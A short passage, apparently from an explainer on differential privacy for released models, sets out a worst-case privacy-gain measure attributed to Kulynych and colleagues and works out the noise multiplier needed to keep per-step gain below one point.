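For high-risk releases, such as a model that anyone can download, Kulynych and colleagues recommend using the largest gain over all baselines, which nobody can lower by choosing a convenient attacker. This gain equals the best advantage in the add-remove membership test. To keep the gain from one training step below 1 point for every baseline, the company would need a noise multiplier of about 40, which is 56 times what it needed when it assumed 10,000 equally likely values.
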